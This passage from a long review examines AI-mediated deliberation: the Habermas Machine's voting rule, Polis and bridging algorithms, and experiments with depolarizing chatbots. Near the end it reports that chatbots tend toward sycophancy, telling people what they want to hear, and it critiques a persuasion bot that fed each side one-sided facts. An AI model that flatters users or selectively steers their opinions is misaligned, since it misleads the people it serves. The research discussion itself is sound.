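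The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats each of the others by majority vote wins. With three statements, the majorities can form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then in effect ignores the narrowest majority. According to the explainer, the researchers chose this rule because near-identical drafts can't split the vote and because it is fairly robust to strategic voting.

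### Five people and three statements

Suppose five people discuss the voting age and the machine drafts three statements. Statement A would lower the age to 16 for all elections, B would try this in local elections first, and C would keep the age at 18. The invented numbers in the table show each person's position, from 0 (strongly against lowering the age) to 10 (strongly in favor), and how much the reward model predicts they would agree with each statement, from 1 to 7.

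| | Own position | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Person 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Person 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

Persons 3, 4 and 5 prefer B to A, and Persons 1, 2 and 3 prefer B to C. B therefore wins both comparisons three to two, although only one person likes it best. Counting only first choices would have given A and C two votes each and put B last.

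An earlier version of the system used predicted strength of agreement instead of rankings. It could choose the statement with the highest average score or the one with the highest minimum score. B would win under both rules here, with an average of 4.8 and a minimum of 4. But unlike rankings, which record only the order of preference, these rules assume that one person's "6" means the same as another's, and they reward people who exaggerate.

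The result depends heavily on the predictions. If the reward model misread Person 3 and put A first, A would have three of the five first places and win outright. The real vote that follows could correct this only if people saw draft B. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or another language. Those people's preferences would then be counted less reliably than everyone else's.

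### What the British experiments found

Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's in 56% of cases, a fairly small advantage over the 50% expected if the two were equally good. According to the LessWrong explainer, the human mediators had no training and came from the same pool as the participants. The result is therefore evidence that the AI writes slightly better statements than an ordinary person would, but not that it outperforms a professional mediator.

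Participants found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less biased than the human ones. The AI's statements were also better at presenting the majority's position, but not significantly different in including the minority's, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's summary of the research, *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*.

The finding most relevant to depolarization is that groups disagreed less after AI mediation, while groups without a mediator did not. The Harvard summary calls the second condition "unmediated discussions", but the LessWrong explainer describes it as only exposure to other people's opinions. If the explainer is right, the comparison shows that AI mediation reduces disagreement more than reading others' opinions does, but not that it works better than conversation. This is still a stricter test than the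 survey-only control group in Dallas provided.

Groups with human mediators converged about as much as groups with the AI. The convergence therefore probably came more from the procedure, in which people write down their reasons, read a synthesis and criticize it, than from the quality of the AI's prose. In Finland, too, opinions changed in much the same way whether a person or software moderated. Equal performance is still useful to organizers who can't afford enough human mediators.

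At a talk in Boston, a political scientist asked how the method would cope with deeply polarized topics like Brexit. Tessler answered that opinions had shifted by a small but significant amount and that deeply entrenched issues remained largely unaffected, according to The GovLab's summary, *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025). Palomo Hernández points out in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that a language model generated the questions and that the researchers then removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. This may have made the test easier, since those are often the questions on which people most need a mediator.

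The reported drop in disagreement also means that views converged within groups of five or fewer, not that the gap between parties narrowed. Views can converge this way just because a lone dissenter gives in. In a session on compulsory voting that the LessWrong explainer reproduces, four of the five participants ended up against fining people who don't vote, and one still disagreed. The group agreed more, but without knowing how strongly everyone felt beforehand, we can't tell whether it moderated or polarized.

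The researchers repeated the experiment with 200 people recruited as a representative sample with help from the Sortition Foundation, a British company that promotes selection by lot. They call this a virtual citizens' assembly, though it resembled one only in how it recruited people, since the AI again acted as mediator. The main findings held up, and on some topics separate groups moved in the same direction.

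This common movement is hard to interpret. People may have simply conformed to their own group's majority. When most of the country leans one way, most small groups will too, so conformity would push nearly all of them in that direction, even though it would push groups with opposite majorities apart. Alternatively, the machine's statements might have favored one side and shifted people's views toward it, but the researchers found no statistical relationship between the bias in those statements and the changes in participants' beliefs.

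### Did the minority get its share?

To find out whose views the group statements reflected, the researchers used text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They found the direction in these numbers that separates "yes" answers to a question from "no" answers, and placed each opinion and group statement along it. Group statements usually fell between the opinions of the people who had contributed to them.

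Suppose "no" is 0 and "yes" is 1, and four members of a group say no while one says yes. A statement that weights everyone equally would be at 0.2. The first round of statements weighted members roughly equally. The statements written after the critiques gave the minority more weight than its share of the group, which would put them above 0.2 in this example, probably because people who dislike the first statement have the most to say about it.

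Some people would call this unfair to the majority, while others would want this protection for a minority that might otherwise lose every time. According to the 2026 paper, organizers could choose the balance openly by changing the voting rule. But a statement's position on a single yes-or-no scale doesn't show whether it kept the minority's reasons or only softened the majority's conclusion, and AI summaries can lose minority views. Bakker and Tessler acknowledged at the Boston talk that the machine might favor majority opinions.

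### Agreement on a text is not depolarization

In the voting-age example, all five people might accept statement B after a revision that adds a review date. Persons 1 and 2 see it as a first step, while Persons 4 and 5 see it as a way to limit the damage. The five people's own positions could still be 9, 8, 5, 2 and 1. The two supporters would average 8.5 and the two opponents 1.5, the same 7-point gap as before the mediation, so the AI would have found common ground without depolarizing anyone.

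Tessler and colleagues effectively concede this in their 2026 definition of common ground. They take the term from linguistics, where it means the propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs. A statement of common ground can even take the form "we agree on X but disagree on Y". Such statements are useful to a town council that needs a policy people can live with, but finding one is different from changing what people believe.

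| Outcome | Did the British experiments measure it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People endorse a joint statement | Yes, through rankings and ratings | They preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's in 56% of cases |
| People change their own position | Yes, through ratings before and after | Small convergence within groups, about the same as with human mediators |
| People dislike their opponents less | No | Unknown |

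Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, objects in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that the Habermas Machine experiments didn't track how participants' attitudes toward each other changed. The machine may therefore have found a compromise in wording without easing the underlying tension. The omission is a pity, because such questions are easy to add. The experiments could have used the same questionnaire as *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a chatbot experiment that asked Americans separately about their own position, how far apart they thought the parties were, and how warmly they felt toward each party.

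In Dallas, ratings of the other party rose by 13 or 14 points after people had spent a weekend in the same small group. Reading a well-balanced paragraph is unlikely to have as large an effect, but it might have some. Someone who learns that an opponent can accept a reasonable statement may think better of them, even without coming to like them in person.

### A deliberation without conversation

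Participants in these experiments never addressed each other. Professional mediators sometimes work in a similar way, keeping the parties in separate rooms and carrying proposals between them. Sætra doesn't think AI mediation of this kind counts as deliberation. He argues that people learn what their opponents value, and come to respect them, through the friction that the machine removes.

Palomo Hernández makes a related complaint that people only write an opinion, rank some statements, write a critique and rank again, always alone, while the machine relates their views to one another. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's further objection that Habermas himself never thought deliberation should be structured around reaching consensus. If Volpe is right, the Habermas Machine is misnamed, but it could still be useful. A more important demand, which the paper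 finds in several critiques, is that people should be able to trace and contest how the system represents their contributions. The Habermas Machine lets them criticize the statement, but it doesn't let them see or correct the model's predictions about them.

The DeepMind researchers accept part of the criticism. Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative" in Boston and agreed that it loses emotional cues and personal bonds. The 2026 paper argues that keeping participants apart also has advantages, because people may be more candid when nobody can judge them and what they write can stay anonymous. In surveys after the experiments, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint and often said they had learned about others' views.

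That is a reasonable defense against the fear of conformity, though a polished statement of what "we" believe can put pressure on people without their noticing. The defense doesn't answer the point about respect and trust. The paper leaves open whether people need them to accept a proposal and put it into practice, and suggests that resolving a conflict may require them more than drafting a document does. A newer experiment by researchers at DeepMind and MIT, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), gives AI a smaller role. The model helps people reflect before they meet, and they then hold the discussion themselves.

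### Scale, sincerity and trust

The case for AI-mediated mass deliberation rests on experiments with groups of five people. Tessler and colleagues (2026) write that modern language models can read enough text to handle far larger groups, but that statements written to win the endorsement of thousands might be short and bland. A statement such as "We all want good schools" would be widely endorsed without resolving any disagreement. A summary of a thousand opinions is also hard to check, and the model may have made some of them up.

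Their proposed solution is to work in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the statements of ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. People could inspect the statements at each level, which makes the process easier to check. But a 10% minority could be spread evenly, with one person at every table. If each table's statement omits that person's view, the next layer will have no trace of a view that a hundred people hold. The researchers say the method needs testing.

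Real stakes could also change how people behave. The machine relies on participants writing what they think, and participants in a paid experiment have little reason to do otherwise. In the example above, Persons 4 and 5 rank the statements C, B, A. Suppose they write opinions that lead the model to predict C, A, B instead. A now beats B by four to one, while B still beats C and C still beats A, each by three to two. Under the Schulze method, B drops out and A and C tie. By pretending to dislike the compromise, B, the two opponents have gained an even chance of getting their favorite statement, C, or their least favorite, A. Most people wouldn't work this out in a single session, but an organized group that used the system repeatedly might.

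The remaining questions are about facts and legitimacy. The machine's designers deliberately left out any check on whether the opinions it combines are well informed, so it has no equivalent of the briefing and expert panel in a Deliberative Poll. The 2026 paper suggests adding an AI that answers factual questions, perhaps from a vetted set of documents. It also notes that people may distrust an algorithm even when it performs well, and raises the question of whether such a system could hold up in a real political dispute. Since DeepMind built the machine and ran the experiments, outsiders have reason to want their own tests. The researchers have published the questions and the data, making their analysis easier to check.

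### Finding agreement that already exists

Older systems look for agreement in what participants have already written. The best known is Polis, where people post short comments and vote on each other's. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each comment. Most cells are empty because nobody votes on everything.

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes how Polis turns this table into a map of opinion. The software fills each empty cell with the average vote on that comment. It then places everyone on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing many dimensions into a few, and groups people who are close together. The paper questions the last two steps, since the compression method isn't designed for yes-or-no data and the grouping method isn't obviously suitable for making sense of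 a deliberation. The groups may therefore partly reflect the choice of methods rather than participants' opinions.

Polis then looks for "group-informed consensus", which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes as comments with a high estimated probability of approval both inside and outside any given group. Organizers can take these comments into a discussion between people. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 104 people voted on AI regulation in December 2024 through vTaiwan, a Taiwanese participation project. Polis sorted them into five opinion groups, and the results guided a workshop in Taipei a few days later. The 44 workshop participants were self-selected, so they don't represent the Taiwanese public.

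Every comment on Polis comes from a participant, and the votes show how each opinion group received it, but Polis can find a compromise only if somebody posts it. The Habermas Machine's statements have no direct link to one person's words, but the machine can write something that nobody in the group has thought of. In the session on compulsory voting, the winning statement suggested that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, which none of the five participants had proposed. Tessler and colleagues also criticize platforms like Polis for reducing deliberation to votes on separate statements, with little room for the reasoning behind them.

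Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, combined the two approaches in much harder circumstances. Between April and July 2024, during the war that followed the attacks of October 7th, they worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate dialogues, because there was too little trust to begin together, and then held a joint one. Participants answered questions anonymously on the platform Remesh and voted on each other's answers, and software estimated the votes they hadn't cast.

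The researchers then searched for statements with support on every side. Their simplest measure was the lowest level of agreement in any group:

bridging score = min(agreement in group 1, agreement in group 2, ...)

Suppose that 95% of one side and 60% of the other agree with statement X, while 74% and 70% agree with statement Y. X has the higher average, but Y has the better bridging score, 70% against 60%. The score also doesn't depend on how many participants each side has. If the first side supplied 80 of 100 participants, X would have 88% support overall and Y only about 73%, but Y would still have the better bridging score. This mattered because the researchers expected unequal numbers and didn't want to turn anyone away.

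With many groups, a single wrong estimate for one of them could sink a good statement. The researchers therefore added a second method, adapted from Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on the social media platform X:

predicted vote = μ + i_person + i_statement + f_person × f_statement

Here μ is the general tendency to agree, and i_person is how readily this person agrees with anything. The last term is positive when the person and the statement lean the same way. The remaining term, i_statement, is the support a statement attracts regardless of which way people lean. The researchers kept statements that scored well on either method.

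A language model from the GPT-4 series started writing only after the statements were chosen. It extracted the separate ideas from them and reworded these clearly, with instructions to preserve the participants' own phrases. Human experts reviewed the drafts, and the participants voted on them. At least 84% of participants on each side supported the final joint statements, which included demands to world leaders.

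Reaching that level of agreement during a war is impressive, and it shows that the method can work despite translation, mistrust and unequal numbers. But the participants were peacebuilders, who had already chosen to work for peace. Konya and colleagues call their work a case study rather than research, and they had little opportunity for controlled comparisons. The 84% measures support for a text, and a search for statements that both sides already like can succeed without anybody changing their mind. Detecting any depolarization would also require private ratings before and after.

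These systems also still need people's time. Low and colleagues point out that AI makes the mediator faster but participants must keep reading, writing and returning as the discussion develops, so they propose AI delegates that do some of this for participants.

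## The case for AI that talks with one person at a time

A chatbot can discuss politics with one person at any hour, with no need to recruit a group or wait for its members to reply. Some researchers want to use such conversations to prepare people for discussions with each other, and they tend to look at how people think and how the later discussion goes. Others think a chatbot can reduce polarization by itself, and they measure opinions and feelings straight after the chat.

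### Help before and during a discussion

An early idea was to help people phrase their messages. In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired Americans who disagreed about gun control for online chats. Before one person in each pair sent a message, a language model suggested politer or more understanding ways to put it, which the sender could accept or ignore. The conversations went better, but opinions on gun control didn't change.

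Newer assistants try to change how people think about an issue. In the 2025 working paper *Beyond argumentation*, Enríquez ran two experiments with 5,000 participants to test a "Socratic" chatbot that asked people to spell out the arguments for their view. As *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) explains, the chatbot added no outside information, so any change of opinion had to come from what people already knew.

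The first experiment concerned gun restrictions based on mental health. People with extreme positions moderated them more after the Socratic dialogue than after writing down their reflections, talking with an AI that helped them manage their emotions, or having an AI correct their grammar. The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter ID, and compared the dialogue only with grammar correction. Participants with extreme positions again moderated them, and they also gave more to causes across the party divide and endorsed fewer extreme comments. These last two results are useful evidence because most experiments of this kind measure only survey answers.

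The result is surprising because, if people become extreme by knowing too many arguments for their own side, asking them to list those arguments should make them more extreme. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* cites earlier research in which people became more moderate after explaining step by step how a policy would work, rather than listing reasons for it. Enríquez's transcripts suggest that the dialogue worked because people considered other perspectives more, even though their arguments got no better.

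The effect was strongest among people who had little confidence in their opinion, took cues from political leaders and rarely dealt with the other party. It was also strongest on abortion, the issue on which the parties had agreed most at the start. The chatbot therefore seems to work best on people who are not firmly committed to their extreme positions, and less well on the committed partisans who most concern researchers of polarization.

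Preparation could also improve the discussion that follows. To test this, researchers at Google DeepMind and MIT recruited 1,173 Americans for 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one policy: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by the police. Everybody first read a short neutral primer. They then spent seven minutes on one of three tasks:

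- talking with an AI "reflector", which asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason;
- answering similar questions in writing, without AI;
- watching an unrelated video.

Finally, each group discussed its policy in a text chat. The researchers scored the messages with the Discourse Quality Index, a standard measure that rewards things like justifying a position, respecting counterarguments and looking for agreement. They report the difference between conditions as Cohen's d:

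d = (average in one condition − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation

Groups that had used the reflector scored higher than those that had watched the video (d = 0.31) or reflected in writing (d = 0.27). An effect of 0.31 means that about 62% of the groups with AI preparation scored above the median video group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The benefit was larger in groups whose members disagreed (d = 0.38). The researchers found no benefit in one-sided groups, but there were only 88 of these across the three conditions.

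Google's Gemma 4 model ran the reflector and graded the discussions, so people who had just spent seven minutes with it might have picked up habits it scores highly. The researchers checked its grades against another Google model's and against human judgments of 108 messages, and found good agreement. That makes the problem less serious, but a larger set of human grades would be more convincing.

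There is less evidence that the reflector depolarized anyone. While preparing for the discussion, 30% of the people who used it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote and 17% of those who watched the video. But by the end of the discussion, people in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount. The distance between the most extreme members of a group shrank most after AI preparation, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, against 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video. The researchers suggest that AI reflection may prepare people for deeper consensus. They show that the distance shrank in each condition, but not that it shrank significantly more with AI.

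Writing alone left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did (d = 0.14). This fits the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that people who reason alone mostly find support for what they already believe. The constituents who deliberated alone in Minozzi and colleagues' experiment did benefit, but they also had to watch videos and face trade-offs. For designers, this means that asking someone to reflect isn't enough, and that the questions and material matter.

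### Chatbots that try to depolarize without a group

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested a more direct approach. In the first of two experiments, 811 Americans rated how much the US should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter excluded anyone who chose 4, which meant keeping support at its current level. The rest talked for up to six minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Walter instructed the treatment group's chatbot to persuade people to choose 4.

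About 33% of the treatment group moved closer to the midpoint, compared with 9% of the control group. On average, the treatment brought people 0.39 points closer. The gap between liberals and conservatives fell 15%, from 1.86 to 1.58, while the control group's gap barely changed. This is a considerable effect for six minutes, given that the party gap in Dallas fell by a little less than a quarter over a whole weekend. However, the treatment covered a single issue, and the participants had all started away from the middle. People also said they understood their opponents better but didn't feel any warmer toward them.

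Walter calls the control group's chatbot neutral, but it had instructions to validate people's opinions and leave them with "stronger confidence in their chosen stance". Slightly more controls moved toward the middle than away from it, so the chatbot mostly didn't make them more extreme, which would have inflated the apparent effect. But it may have kept some people from moving toward the middle as they otherwise would have, so a neutral chatbot would have been a better comparison.

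Walter's second experiment, on whether to reduce immigration, compared the chatbot with human persuaders and with a written list of ten arguments, five for each side. Each human persuader talked to someone from the opposite side and earned a dollar if they changed that person's opinion. Readers of the list moved 0.24 points toward the midpoint, compared with 0.14 for people who talked with the chatbot and 0.10 for people who talked with a human. The differences between the three groups were not significant, and neither was the change after talking with a human.

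The chatbot was no more persuasive than a page of text, even though participants enjoyed it more and felt that it addressed their concerns better. This gives little support to the case for conversation. The chatbot used more arguments than the humans did (a median of five against three), and people's views moved less in chats where it used more arguments. The experiment also had no untreated control group, so some of the movement toward the middle could be regression to the mean.

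Talking with a human seemed to make people slightly colder toward their opponents, and talking with the chatbot slightly warmer. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was. However, people who knew they were about to meet a human already rated their opponents at 57 out of 100, compared with 48 in the other groups. Part of the later drop may have been this early warmth fading.

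### Arguing back, politely or bluntly

Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, separated what a chatbot argues from how it argues. They ran two experiments with 1,035 Americans in early 2025. Each participant rated four issues, such as gun regulation and energy policy, and explained their view on the one where they were most extreme. A chatbot then argued against that view. One version was blunt, while another acknowledged the person's view, hedged its own claims and asked questions. The control group instead chatted with a bot about their experience with firefighters.

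Both versions made opinions less extreme by about the same amount (d = 0.28 for the blunt one and 0.27 for the polite one). Only the polite one made people feel warmer than controls toward someone who disagreed with them (d = 0.23). The blunt one left people feeling colder than the firefighter chat did. Tone apparently affected people's feelings but not how much the arguments moved their opinions. The effect on opinions comes from pooling the two experiments and was not significant in the first one alone.

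Participants also said they were more willing to talk with a human opponent after talking with the polite bot than after the blunt one (d = 0.29). This gives some support to the idea that AI can lead people back to human discussion, although people who say they would talk to an opponent may not do it.

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people should argue for their own view or play devil's advocate. Of the 527 participants, 469 argued with a chatbot that opposed the position they had to defend, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Earlier classroom studies had favored playing devil's advocate, and the researchers expected the same result.

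They found the reverse. People who argued for their own view softened more, both in their opinion (d = 0.20) and in how differently they rated people who agreed and disagreed with them (d = 0.21). This is probably because the chatbot supplied the other side's case. When people argued against their own view, the chatbot argued eloquently for what they really believed, and they had to come up with the opposing arguments themselves. Playing devil's advocate with a chatbot can therefore expose people to a mix of arguments closer to an enclave's than it might seem.

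Arguing for one's own view with the chatbot changed opinions clearly more than writing an essay for it did (d = 0.43). It also changed feelings more, but that difference fell just short of significance (d = 0.33). Among people arguing against their own view, the chatbot changed neither opinions nor feelings more than the essay did, and it left them with less understanding of the other side. The essay groups were small, so these comparisons are rough. About 17% of the people assigned to argue against their own view didn't do so, which probably made that task look less effective than it is.

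### Opponents who agree and allies who don't

In the 2026 experiment *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans wrote down their view on a political issue they cared about, then exchanged up to four messages with a chatbot. The chatbot claimed to be a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. In ordinary life, people can usually guess someone's opinion from their party, but using a chatbot let the researchers vary party and opinion separately.

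The baseline was a bot from the participant's own party that agreed with them. Compared with that, an agreeing bot from the other party lowered the thermometer gap by 5.3 points, mostly because people felt warmer toward the other party. People also estimated that the parties were closer together, by 9.6 points on a 100-point scale. A disagreeing bot from the participant's own party lowered the thermometer gap by 3.1 points, but mainly because people felt colder toward their own side. That counts as affective depolarization by the usual measure, though it isn't what most people hope for from political conversation. Participants' own positions didn't change detectably in any condition.

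The size of these effects is hard to judge because the baseline was a chat with an agreeable ally. Such a chat may itself widen the thermometer gap, in which case part of the apparent reduction comes from a wider gap in the baseline condition. The researchers propose the chatbot as a way to study a mechanism that is hard to isolate among humans, not as a cure for polarization. If an invented Republican who agrees with Democrats can improve feelings, real Republicans who do so might be more convincing.

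The table compares the main immediate results. A positive d means an improvement, and a negative number of points means a reduction.

| Experiment | Comparison | Outcome | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond argumentation* | Reflective writing, help with emotions, or grammar correction | Extremeness of position on gun restrictions | Significant moderation among people with extreme positions |
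| *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* | Unrelated video | Quality of the later group discussion | d = 0.31 |
| Walter, Ukraine | Bot that reinforced people's views | Distance from the midpoint of a 1–7 scale | −0.39 points |
| Walter, immigration | The same people before the chat | Distance from the midpoint of a 1–7 scale | −0.14 points |
| Hruschka and Appel, polite bot | Chat about firefighters | Distance from the midpoint of an 11-point scale | d = 0.27 |
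| Hruschka and Appel, polite bot | Chat about firefighters | Warmth toward someone who disagrees | d = 0.23 |
| Zhu and colleagues, own view | Essay for one's own view | Difference in ratings of people who agree and disagree | d = 0.33, just short of significance |
| Zhu and colleagues, opposite view | Essay against one's own view | Difference in ratings of people who agree and disagree | d = 0.08, not significant |
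| *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, agreeing opponent | Agreeing bot from one's own party | Thermometer gap | −5.3 points |

Ranking these chatbots by effect size would be misleading because they were compared with very different things: an essay, a chat about firefighters and a bot that flatters people's opinions. Their effects on feelings are also small compared with those in Dallas, where the thermometer gap fell by 10 to 15 points more among participants than among controls. Most measurements were taken within minutes of the conversation, and follow-up surveys found that only some effects lasted.

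### Is it deliberation or persuasion?

Walter's prompt gave the chatbot a different set of arguments for each side. One argument for people who wanted to cut aid to Ukraine was that the United States pays fairly little, about 0.35% of its GDP, while one for people who wanted to increase aid was that it pays a lot, about $175 billion. Walter fact-checked the arguments, and both figures can be correct, but by design each person would hear only the figure that pushed them toward the middle.

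A defender could point to Fishkin's premise that most partisans have heard only one side. If so, giving each camp the arguments it hasn't heard might have the same effect as giving everyone a balanced briefing, in less time. But the chatbot was also instructed to tell people that the moderate position was the best one, and to end the conversation only once they were convinced. The organizers of a Deliberative Poll, by contrast, don't decide beforehand where opinions should end up.

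In Dallas, Democrats moved away from the midpoint on the proposal to admit fewer refugees, while Republicans crossed it. A chatbot with Walter's instructions would have tried to move the Democrats toward the midpoint. It might have narrowed the party gap just as much, but by leading people to a different conclusion from the one they reached after hearing both sides.

Walter defends the midpoint of the scale as a natural, neutral choice because most people agree that depolarization is worthwhile but disagree as soon as someone names a particular position. The midpoint was also the most common answer before he excluded the people who gave it. Participants knew they would discuss politics with an AI, and the AI argued openly for its position.

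These points make the experiment easier to justify, but they don't make the midpoint neutral. Suppose survey respondents choose how many refugees a country should admit each year, on a scale from 0 to 100,000. If the survey's author extends the scale to 200,000, the midpoint moves from 50,000 to 100,000, even though the arguments for and against admitting refugees haven't changed. In the Ukraine experiment, the midpoint was the current policy. If the government had already ended all aid, a chatbot given the same instruction would have argued for giving none.

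Moderation is a bad goal on some issues. Hruschka and Appel argue that nobody should try to depolarize a debate in which one side holds racist, sexist or otherwise antidemocratic views, because a chatbot might convince people that oppressing a minority has some merit. They therefore chose issues on which they thought less extreme positions would help people cooperate. That is a reasonable precaution for an experiment, but in a public service someone would have to make the political decision about which debates qualify.

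Hruschka and Appel told their chatbots to argue against each person's view but gave them no particular position to promote. This is still persuasion, but it is closer to what an opponent does in an ordinary discussion. Enríquez's chatbot is easier to defend because it only asked people for their own arguments. Participants felt as much in control of their opinions as the comparison groups did. That is reassuring, though people may not notice when a series of questions is leading them toward a conclusion.

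Another way to tell deliberation from persuasion is to ask why people changed their minds. In Walter's immigration experiment, people who trusted the source and reinterpreted what they already knew moved further toward the middle, while enjoyment made no difference. Walter also concludes that learning new information helped. However, one regression in the paper links learning with moving toward the midpoint, and another links it with ending up further away. The two use nearly the same data and should give the same result, so one probably has an error in how it codes the answers. Even without the error, people may say they learned a lot because they have just changed their minds.

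Zhu and colleagues found that people's feelings improved more when they argued for their own view, and that changes of opinion could account for only about 15% of that extra improvement. Most of it therefore didn't depend on the chatbot persuading them. People may have discovered that someone can disagree with them without being unpleasant.

### Comparing chatbots with real Deliberative Polls

Researchers could compare a chatbot's influence with that of a process people already regard as fair, without first deciding which opinion is right. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is a benchmark that does this with 65 proposals from four Deliberative Polls held between 2019 and 2023, including the one in Dallas. It records how far the average opinion on each proposal moved in the polls, then measures how a conversation with a chatbot changed opinions on the same proposals.

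*DeliberationBench* recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the model, and the rest talked with it about travel. The researchers wanted to know how the models behave by default, so they didn't ask the models to persuade or depolarize. According to the supplement, their only instruction to the models in the political chats was to keep their name and maker secret. They encouraged the participants to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner and explore their own views.

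Average opinion tended to move in the same direction after the chats as it had in the polls. The relationship was statistically significant both for US political issues and for proposals about how AI chatbots should behave, which make up more than half of the benchmark. There was no such relationship among people who talked about travel, so discussing the topic must have made the difference. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants liked some much more than others.

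This finding counts against the fear that popular chatbots push people in directions they wouldn't choose after hearing both sides. But a positive correlation doesn't show whether opposing camps got closer, because it uses only everyone's average opinion. In the invented example below, equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans start at 8 and 4, respectively, on each proposal.

| Proposal | Average change in the poll | Party gap in the poll | Average change after the chat | Party gap after the chat |
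|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 4 → 2 | +0.5 | 4 → 4 |
| B | 0 | 4 → 2 | 0 | 4 → 4 |
| C | −1 | 4 → 2 | −0.5 | 4 → 4 |

The average changes from the poll and the chatbot have a correlation of 1, but only the poll narrows the party gaps, halving each one. The chatbot moves both parties equally, so the gaps between them stay the same.

The real data showed a similar pattern. The party gap shrank by an average of 0.31 points in the Deliberative Polls and grew by 0.03 points after the chats, which is indistinguishable from no change. Hewitt and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, but in one they had planned, the spread of opinions also shrank in the polls and grew slightly after the chats. That increase wasn't significantly different from the one in the travel group, so it's too early to say that chatbots polarize people.

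The comparison may understate what deliberation can do. The researchers left out immigration because the facts had changed since the polls, and immigration was one of the subjects on which the parties in Dallas moved closest together. They also compared a ten-minute chat with a much longer event that included experts and other citizens, which is a good reason not to attribute the shortfall to the models. The result still counts against the hope that a short chat could replace the event.

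A correlation also can't show why people changed their minds. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, an essay about the project, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt accept that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They would use the benchmark alongside tests of whether models are accurate and fair to different viewpoints. They regard a negative correlation as a warning sign, but don't want developers to train models to maximize the correlation. The benchmark also assumes that another random sample of citizens would have changed its mind in roughly the same way, which is hard to check without repeating the polls.

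The researchers suggest that the chats may have failed to narrow the party gap because of sycophancy, since chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear and human opponents usually don't. They didn't test this explanation, but it would fit with the experiments in which chatbots did reduce issue polarization. The bots used by Walter and by Hruschka and Appel had instructions to argue back, and Enríquez's had instructions to make people examine their reasons. A model opened on a phone has no such instructions unless its developer or user provides them, and the people who most need an opponent are probably the least likely to ask for one.

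## The case that people must meet each other

A weekend of deliberation in Dallas warmed people to the other party by 13 or 14 degrees, and none of the chatbots had nearly as large an effect. Researchers who think hostility fades when people deal with actual opponents would expect this. Democratic theorists add a moral argument that citizens owe each other reasons for the policies they want to impose, and that a machine can't give those reasons for them. On either view, people still have to meet each other, though AI can help them do so.

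### The contact hypothesis

Studies from the late 1940s suggested that desegregated housing and workplaces had reduced prejudice against Black Americans. Gordon Allport based his contact hypothesis on these studies in 1954, as Paluck, Green and Green recount in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*. He doubted that contact alone would help, since it could reinforce the existing hierarchy. He expected it to work best under four conditions: equal status within the situation, a common goal, cooperation to reach it, and the support of law, custom or authorities.

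The table is a rough judgment of what each format keeps.

| Format | Whom people deal with | Equal status | Common goal and cooperation | Institutional support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative Poll in person | Opponents in the same room | Yes | Yes, they choose questions for the experts | Yes |
| Automated moderator | Opponents on video | Yes, with the same time limits for everyone | Yes, the same task | Depends on the organizer |
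| AI mediator | Nobody directly | Yes, every ranking counts equally | A joint text, but each person works on it alone | Depends on the organizer |
| AI assistant | Whoever is in the discussion it supports | As in that discussion | As in that discussion | Depends on the organizer |
| Depolarizing chatbot | A machine | No second group is present | Usually none | Depends on the organizer |
| AI delegate | Nobody, since the delegates deal with each other | Only among delegates | Only among delegates | Depends on the organizer |

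The formats differ more in whether participants have any contact at all than in how well they meet Allport's conditions for it. Written exchanges under an alias may even give participants more equal status than a meeting does, because nobody can see or hear who is rich or well educated.

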